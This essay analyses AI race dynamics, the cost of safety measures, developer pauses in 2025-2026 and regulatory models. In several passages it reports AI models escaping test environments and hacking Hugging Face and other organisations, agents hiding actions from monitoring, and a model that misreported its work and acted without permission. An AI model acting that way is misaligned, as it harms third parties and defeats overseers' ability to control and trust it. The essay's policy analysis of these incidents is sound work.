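In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game for money, each as a company racing against one other participant. They recruited volunteers online, paid each £2 for about 20 minutes and offered a bonus of up to £5. The main analysis includes 338 of the 471 people recruited.

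In every round, choosing Safe moved a participant forward one step and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately. If the rival chose Safe, it earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1; if the rival chose Unsafe, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize. The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants could see their own current risk on the screen.

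Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds in both groups. They also expected general willingness to gamble, measured with a separate choice between bets, to predict unsafe choices, but they found no significant relationship.

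The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing some of the results. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a modest increase that was barely significant in a direct comparison and disappeared in the analysis that also accounted for earlier events in the race.

The failure of the first prediction is also a problem for the theory. In Han and colleagues' formula, the threshold for choosing safety is 78%, which lies between the 60% and 90% risk levels, so behaviour should have changed sharply from one group to the other. Participants also gave up a lot of money. A winner who had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% group and about a one-in-two chance in the 90% group.

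Part of the explanation may be that a single unsafe round was enough to win. In a nine-round race (the expected length) against a rival who is always safe, a participant who is also always safe ties and earns 59 units. One who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units in total, with a 10% chance of losing it all in the 90% group. Expected earnings are then about 99 units in the 90% group and 109 in the 10% group. A higher maximum risk therefore did little to reduce the temptation to get slightly ahead, although it greatly reduced the expected earnings from being unsafe in every round.

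The firmest result came from an exploratory analysis, in which participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Their odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version of the analysis, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 65 to 70% of the time. In the preregistered analysis, however, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis accounts for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others overall, so some of the apparent copying may come from habits that a pair had already settled into.

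The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Four versions of the main analysis include race position, and a lead significantly reduced unsafe choices in only one of them. In that version, when both participants had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe choices. In the two simplest versions, participants who were ahead were, if anything, less careful. The effect of position is also hard to separate from copying the rival's choice, because a participant usually falls behind when the rival has chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their results are associations and don't prove that one choice caused the next.

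### What volunteers can show about companies

The experiment's results give some support to the assumption in race models that people respond to a rival's conduct even if they don't especially like taking risks. They also cast doubt on models in which developers weigh the danger precisely, since participants who could see their risk of losing everything didn't adjust their behaviour to it as the theory predicted.

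These results can't show how strongly a company would react. Someone playing for £2 loses little by being reckless, whereas a company has staff and a reputation to protect and answers to investors and regulators. Several people also discuss its major decisions, and they may be more careful than a volunteer, or more afraid of losing. A company can talk to its rivals, wait for their next release or sell a different product, none of which was possible in the game. An unsafe choice in the experiment endangered only the person who made it, so the results can't show how people treat risks that fall mostly on others.

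The experiment can't show whether people would have been safer without a rival, because everyone had one. It also can't show whether a smaller tax would have made them more careful, because Unsafe was always 50% faster. Researchers could run the same race with Unsafe 1%, 10% or 50% faster and add a group that plays alone. If participants chose Unsafe almost as often for a 1% advantage as for a 50% one, that would support the small-tax view. If they mostly stayed safe at 1%, people would be less sensitive to narrow leads than the theory assumes, and lowering the tax would help more than Han and colleagues' thresholds imply.

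## What developers did when safety was costly

Participants in that experiment had only a few pounds at stake. In 2026 several leading AI developers faced a similar choice with far more to lose, and they stopped training, held models back or restricted functions that customers wanted. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had rewritten their safety policies to let themselves take fewer precautions if rivals were careless or close behind.

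### Policies that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has said that OpenAI may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that safeguards on one system prevent less harm once criminals can use another system without them. Under this clause, one careless developer could lead a more careful one to lower its standards.

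In February 2026, Anthropic relaxed its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the commitment because of what might happen if one developer paused for safety and others didn't. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the 2013 race model with public information, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

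Competition also appears to have shortened testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may be true, but some dangers take people a long time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

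### The decisions

In the first three rows below, the developer avoided a cost or made it easier to avoid one later, while in the other rows the developer accepted a cost.

| Date | Decision | Length or cost | Trigger | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | Avoids a handicap against a careless rival | Possible release of a high-risk system by a rival | Anthropic still promised to pause if it couldn't control a model |
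| April 2025 (reported) | OpenAI shortens testing | Saves up to several months | Competition, according to the report | DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 in January |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Avoids having to pause alone | Concern that rivals wouldn't pause | OpenAI already had its clause |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic holds back Mythos | About four months and part of its lead | Anthropic's own judgement | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro |
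| July and August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until August 28 | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | Anthropic suspended some of its own work |
| August 2026 | Anthropic suspends outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by Claude during tests | OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development |
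| September 2026 | OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | Only a small group has access at first | "Critical" rating for hacking ability | Anthropic blocked some cyber tasks in Fable 5.1 |
| September 2026 (reported) | Meta delays a Muse model | Length unclear | Safety and security concerns | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
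| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Loses a launch planned for October | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Google released four Gemini 4 models by November 18 |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | OpenAI had resumed training; Google kept releasing models |

**OpenAI's first pause.** In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other unnamed services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). At about the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which graders score a model's attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it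 intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued afterwards under stricter controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount in money. Its one figure for the alignment tax is that monitoring the models' actions and reasoning adds about 20% to the computing the models use when they run, including their attempts at tasks during training. If those attempts took half of a training run's computing, monitoring would increase the whole run's computing by 10%. If computing grows fivefold a year, as assumed earlier, a developer that couldn't get extra processors would fall about three weeks behind.

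OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1. By then it had given Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", which means that with the right tools a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Other customers could use the rest of Astra, but OpenAI warned them that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

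**The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra.** In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

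That pause therefore produced security improvements, though outsiders still had doubts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that examines AI systems, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the repairs.

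On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Its predecessor, which OpenAI had in September called its most aligned model to date, had done better on both counts. The safety gains from one model evidently didn't carry over to the next without further work.

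**Anthropic and Meta.** In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta disclosed the same month that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

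On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It also wanted better alignment and stronger protection against model theft. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The pretraining delay was still in force in early December, and Anthropic had said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

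### How much the delays cost

Anthropic's six-week training delay was nearly as long as the median leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead over China is six to twelve months, the delay uses up 12 to 23% of it. The delay may also matter more than it would have a year earlier. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

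A six-week delay in pretraining may delay Anthropic's other work by less than six weeks, because the company is continuing smaller experiments, and what it learns can improve the later run. In UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that this research will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His group's model predicts a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The group found a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research,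 it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

According to one forecasting model, the 14-day wait would slow dangerous capabilities more than the six-week delay that made the headlines. Both estimates are highly uncertain, and neither measures lost sales. Releasing a model late could cost a company weeks of revenue while giving safety researchers only a few extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive.

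Earlier in the year, Anthropic may have given up more. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, cites an October statement by Amodei that the company had held back Mythos from February to June. He thought this had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. In November he repeated that the company had at times given up revenue or large parts of its lead. Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes as thezvi, accepts only part of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

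The stock market gives no clear estimate either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. But Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the company that day, which forced index funds to buy. The company had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, so part of the news was already public. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though it would be hard to argue that they saw it as a disaster.

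### What the record says about the four views

OpenAI stopped important training twice within about ten weeks, for 25 days in all, while Anthropic and Google kept releasing models. These pauses contradict the strictest form of the small-tax view, which holds that developers with close rivals refuse any alignment tax.

A milder form of the same view fits better. Most delays with a published length lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, roughly the time a developer can lose without falling a generation behind. The longest was Anthropic's four months with Mythos, when, according to Amodei, the company had a lead of several months. A company that uses its lead for safety and stops delaying before the lead runs out behaves much like the leader in the 2013 model. But Amodei was describing his own company, and a rival could have caught up in four months.

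The events after July support the view that emphasizes danger. Between June and August, OpenAI began to accept delays it hadn't accepted before, although the distance between rivals and the reward for winning hadn't changed much. The obvious change was that its agents had attacked other companies. Each developer could now see how it might be held responsible for a similar attack, so it stood to bear more of the potential harm itself. But an incident also attracts regulators and alarms customers, and these pressures could have led even a developer that cared nothing about catastrophe to accept delays.

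Some restraint probably served the developers' commercial interests. Few companies would want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it has done, so GPT-6.1 Astra's faults made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Shelving the launch cost OpenAI less because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on better models. Anthropic also had other models to sell, having released updated Fable and Mythos models on November 9, three weeks before it announced its delay.

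Amodei describes another commercial benefit, recruitment, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for researchers can spread a safe method that customers would never notice. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise whatever they think will impress Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

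The limits on Astra's cyber functions are harder to explain by a profit motive. Security professionals wanted those functions, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at first than it intended in the long run. It accepted that some paying customers would notice the loss, mainly to protect people who might never use its products.

None of these decisions shows whether a developer would accept a tax as large as Yudkowsky expects. A company that accepts a six-week delay might still refuse a two-year one. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

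### What would have happened otherwise

Measuring how much a developer gave up for safety requires knowing what it would have done otherwise, which outsiders almost never know. They saw neither Anthropic's original schedule for November nor the reasons behind it. If the company wouldn't have had enough processors until mid-December anyway, safety would account for only two or three of the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised a similar possibility, that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would naturally spend the time on later stages of training.

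Anthropic disclosed the delay in October in the document it filed before selling shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. The same document warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. This makes it likely that Anthropic really moved the date, but it doesn't show how much earlier the model would otherwise have been ready.

After the July attack, OpenAI needed to repair its research systems before it could safely resume training. Another escape might have led to lawsuits or a longer shutdown, so the two-week pause may have saved the company money. But the pause lost it two weeks if nothing else would have gone wrong. Nobody can tell from the pause alone which of these alternatives OpenAI had in mind.

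The public record is also selective. Companies readily announce safety delays but seldom announce that they skipped a test or released a model early. The Financial Times, for example, learned about shortened testing from people involved. The record would also omit a quiet decision never to start a dangerous project. Counting announced pauses therefore can't show how often developers accept a safety tax.

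Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could fill part of the gap. If a developer gave them its planned dates before each safety decision, they could later compare the plan with what happened and ask whether processors, staffing or safety work caused any delay. They would also see which safeguards the developer considered and rejected. Doing this at several companies would show much more clearly than announcements can how the size of the alignment tax affects adoption of safe methods.

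### Amodei's case for slowing down together

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind partly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a group of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

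Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay provides at most about an eighth of that time. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could provide the rest without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

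His plan has three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, which lets outsiders check a company's conduct but needn't slow the company much. On speed, Anthropic likewise adopted its 14-day wait alone, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from everyone.

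In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gave numbers that help explain why a company might slow down a little on its own, but not a lot. Suppose Anthropic believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if a rival does. With even odds of being first, the overall chance is 70%. Suppose also that working more slowly would raise the 80% to 90%. Slowing down then helps only if Anthropic's chance of being first stays above one in three. If it drops to one in four, the overall chance of AI going well falls to 67.5%.

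An obvious weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if all do, each has a reason to keep up with the others. Anthropic's speed then adds to the pressure on its rivals. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leading company can also raise everyone's standards. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed, especially since a company in second place can also set an example.

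Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September essay, and that Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. But supporting a shared slowdown requires little of a company until somebody slows down, and Musk soon qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a developer's own tests.

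Google's releases in the autumn show what worries Amodei. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google said the last one ranked first on an index of programming agents. Anthropic won many of its customers because its models were good at programming, so a long delay in that area could be expensive for the company.

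### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the proposal because he thought the United States would lose ground to China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. China's state-run Global Times criticized the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

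Trump's objection is weak against a six-week delay but much stronger against the year or two that Amodei wants. If the American lead over China is 6 to 12 months, a slowdown that long would use it up unless China also slowed down or American policy widened the gap. Amodei hopes tighter chip controls and better protection against theft will widen it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the situation Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader would pause but the weaker side races. The column argues that, in their model, the weaker side stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't achieve that. On this reading, Amodei gives too little attention to sharing evidence of danger with China.

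Other critics distrust the people asking for the slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating the largest developers would let them write the rules and keep competitors out. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

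A leading company gains something from a shared slowdown, because its rivals lose time in which to overtake it. Amodei's support for one is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a large alignment tax, though this doesn't make his argument about rivals wrong. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. It contrasts the biologists who agreed on limits to early genetic engineering in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

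## Whether rules can make every developer pay

A developer loses less by adopting a safe method if a common rule makes its rivals adopt it too. The two companies competing for a prize of 200 each have an expected payoff of 180 if neither adopts the safe method and 184 if both do, but either can gain about 1.6 by skipping it, whatever the other does. If skipping the method cost a company more than 1.6 on average under a rule, both would adopt it and end up with 184. They might therefore support a law requiring a method that neither would adopt on its own.

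When both companies comply, neither falls behind the other, so each bears only the direct cost of the method. But each is still tempted to cheat, because it would get ahead by skipping the method while its rival complies. The penalty has to cancel that gain. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be about 3.3.

### What a fine can deter

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose AI models is 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion sees a 50% chance of paying the maximum if it skips a safe method. Its expected fine is €150 million, or 1.5% of turnover. Complying is cheaper if the method would lower turnover by 1%, but risking the fine is cheaper if the method would lower it by 2%. The chance of a maximum fine would have to exceed two-thirds to outweigh that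 2% alignment tax, and a single fine could not outweigh a tax of more than 3% for this developer, even if the fine were certain.

The tax here is the share of turnover a developer loses, which may be much larger than the loss of performance behind it. If a developer loses 10% of its sales when its model is 1% worse than a rival's, even a fine it is certain to receive won't persuade it to accept that 1% loss of performance. But a fine comes entirely out of profit, whereas a developer that loses customers also saves the cost of serving them. If that cost is half of each euro of sales, a 2% fall in turnover lowers profit by only €100 million, so the expected fine of €150 million is enough after all.

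The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market. Suppose the EU accounts for a fifth of the developer's sales, and the Commission would exclude the developer from that market whenever it imposed a fine. With the same 50% chance, an exclusion of just over 18 days would add 0.5% of turnover to the expected cost, enough to raise it above the 2% tax. A year's exclusion would add 10%.

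American state fines are far smaller than the EU's. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois sets the same amounts, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, or $3 million about every 24 minutes. The EU maximum on the same sales would be nearly $2 billion. State fines could add up over several violations, and bad publicity might worry a developer more than the payment. But a developer that looked only at the fine would rather pay it than comply with any duty that lost it half an hour of sales.

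### What the current rules require

None of the main rules in place by December 2026 prescribes a particular safe method or limits how fast developers may build more capable models.

| Rule | Safe method | Outside audit | Disclosure | Limit on speed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but choose how | No yearly audit; providers must test their models | Technical records and serious incidents, to regulators | None | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
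| California SB 53 | Developer writes its own safety framework | None | Framework; critical incidents within 15 days | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer writes and follows its own framework | None, though a state centre will help review frameworks | Framework and model reports; critical incidents within 72 hours | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration open |
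| Illinois SB 315 | Developer writes and follows its own framework | Yearly | Framework, model reports and audit summary; critical incidents within 72 hours | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Companies choose their own controls | Outside auditor or evaluator | No duty to publish audit results | None | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary |

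Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws share a template. They cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

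These laws mainly hold developers to promises they wrote themselves. Under the Illinois law, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rule like this would have let Anthropic drop its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, as long as it explained why. Holding developers to their own promises could even discourage strict ones, because a developer can avoid the legal risk of breaking a promise by not making it.

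Illinois goes furthest by requiring an audit, which DLA Piper (2026) described in July as the only such requirement in American AI law. The developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of these models. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that follows a weak one can pass.

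The White House accord has a similar weakness and no penalties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. They also agreed to keep their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models had done during tests. But the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company could pass a different test. Gan expects that the accord won't slow the race.

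State reporting duties cause little delay either, because developers can publish a model's safety report on the day they release it. A federal order that President Trump signed in June 2026 comes closer to slowing developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft gave the government 90 days to review powerful models before release, and that the signed order cut this to 30 days after industry objected. Even a 90-day review might delay customers' access more than research, since a developer could use the finished model internally to build the next one. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would apply to that internal use.

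Some state rules do cover developers' internal use of models. New York will require large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, so a rule that applied only to released models would not have covered that danger. Regulators could learn of such risks earlier from these summaries, but the requirement doesn't oblige developers to stop using the models.

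New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration strongly opposes them, and two members of Congress, one from each party, have published a draft bill that would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit developers.

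### Cheaper computing for some developers

Governments can also influence the race through prices. Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer multiplies both amounts by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

$$c^{\,\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

where *θ* is again the size of the alignment tax, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. Suppose both are 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples. If *θ* is 1.5, doubling all computing lowers odds of 9 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1, so the chance of a safe outcome drops from 90% to 88%. Raising the price of computing for everyone, for instance through a levy on chips, would then make AI safer. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the computing raises the chance to about 91%, and a levy would do harm. With these values, the levy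 helps only if *θ* is above 1.

A government could instead subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, and the developer can win while still spending heavily on safety. In the model, this can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100% as the government likes. A small subsidy can lower that chance. When the alignment tax is high and the subsidy helps a weaker developer catch up, the closer race leads both developers to take less care over safety. If the subsidy goes to the developer that most fears a disaster, a less worried rival may take more risks to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to offset them.

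Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, and they don't claim to have proved them. In the model, developers can't leave the race, and the prize is worth the same whenever it is won. If developers also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake, even a very large subsidy might not make the outcome safe. The subsidy also isn't tied to safety, so a developer can use the cheaper computing to improve performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest that later work study discounts for developers that commit to a given level of safety, which would be closer to paying the alignment tax for them.

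### Sharing the winner's profits

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the 2013 race model. If the winner donates a share *τ* of the prize, the teams behave as if their enmity had dropped from *e* to

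$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

where *w* measures how little the developers value the donations. If *w* is 0, they value a donated dollar as much as one they win themselves. If *w* is 1, a donation is worth nothing to them.

Suppose two fully hostile developers, each aware of the other's capability, face a tax of 50% of the capability range. They pledge half of the prize, and *w* is 0.4. Their effective enmity drops from 1 to 0.625. The paper's formulas then give a 28% chance of disaster, down from 42%, and an expected payoff of 0.40 for each developer, up from 0.29. Both gain because the loser now benefits from the donations and the prize is more likely to survive. The pledge raises the payoff by 36% at this tax, but by only about 14% at a tax of 10%. This agrees with Bova and colleagues' finding that developers have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

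The choice of causes matters a great deal. If *w* is 1, the pledge has no effect on safety, because it shrinks the prize without making defeat less bad. In this model, a government that taxed the winner and spent the money on things developers didn't care about would not change the race. That result depends on the assumption that a disaster leaves everyone with zero. If the companies also have existing businesses to lose, a smaller prize gives them a reason to be careful.

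The clause takes effect only if all developers sign, to stop some from waiting for others to join. Bova and colleagues report that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. The winner might still refuse to pay, and they note that it could even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Any fine due after the race has the same problem, because a regulator may no longer be able to collect it once a winner has emerged. Penalties therefore have to work while developers are still competing.

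### When regulation helps and when it harms

Han and colleagues used their model of a race with repeated steps to study when regulation is worthwhile. When the final prize is large and unsafe development is 50% faster, regulation helps two developers only if the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. In that range, they develop unsafely even though both would earn more if both were safe. Below it, forcing them to be safe would lower their earnings, and above it, they choose safety anyway. The lower limit ignores harm to the public, so the more useful finding is that a rule can be unnecessary when the risk is high.

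In Han and colleagues' model, regulators can also catch unsafe developers during the race, and a developer they catch earns nothing in that round. When almost all of the payoff comes from the final prize, this has practically no effect on the limits above, even if regulators catch half of all unsafe rounds. A developer racing for lasting dominance will accept losing some current sales, so a fine based on a year's turnover may not slow it down either.

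In a slower race, where developers earn most of their money along the way, the same enforcement is very effective. With the paper's main numbers and no enforcement, an always-safe developer does better than an always-unsafe one only if the risk is above about 64%. If regulators catch half of the unsafe rounds and the lost sales go to the rival, the safe developer does better even when there is no risk. Enforcement can therefore be too strict. At a 5% risk, unsafe developers would average 1.9 per round without enforcement and safe ones only 1, so the rule would nearly halve developers' earnings to remove a small danger. Jensen and colleagues cite later work by Han's group, which found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can each reduce risk, but only taxes can lead to overregulation.

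### Developers that a rule does not reach

A national rule may only handicap the developers it covers. In Gan's model, if a rule lowered the share of computing that all three developers spend on capability research from 50% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 52%. If the rule bound only one of them, the other two would cut their shares only slightly, to 46%, and the chance would drop only to 68%.

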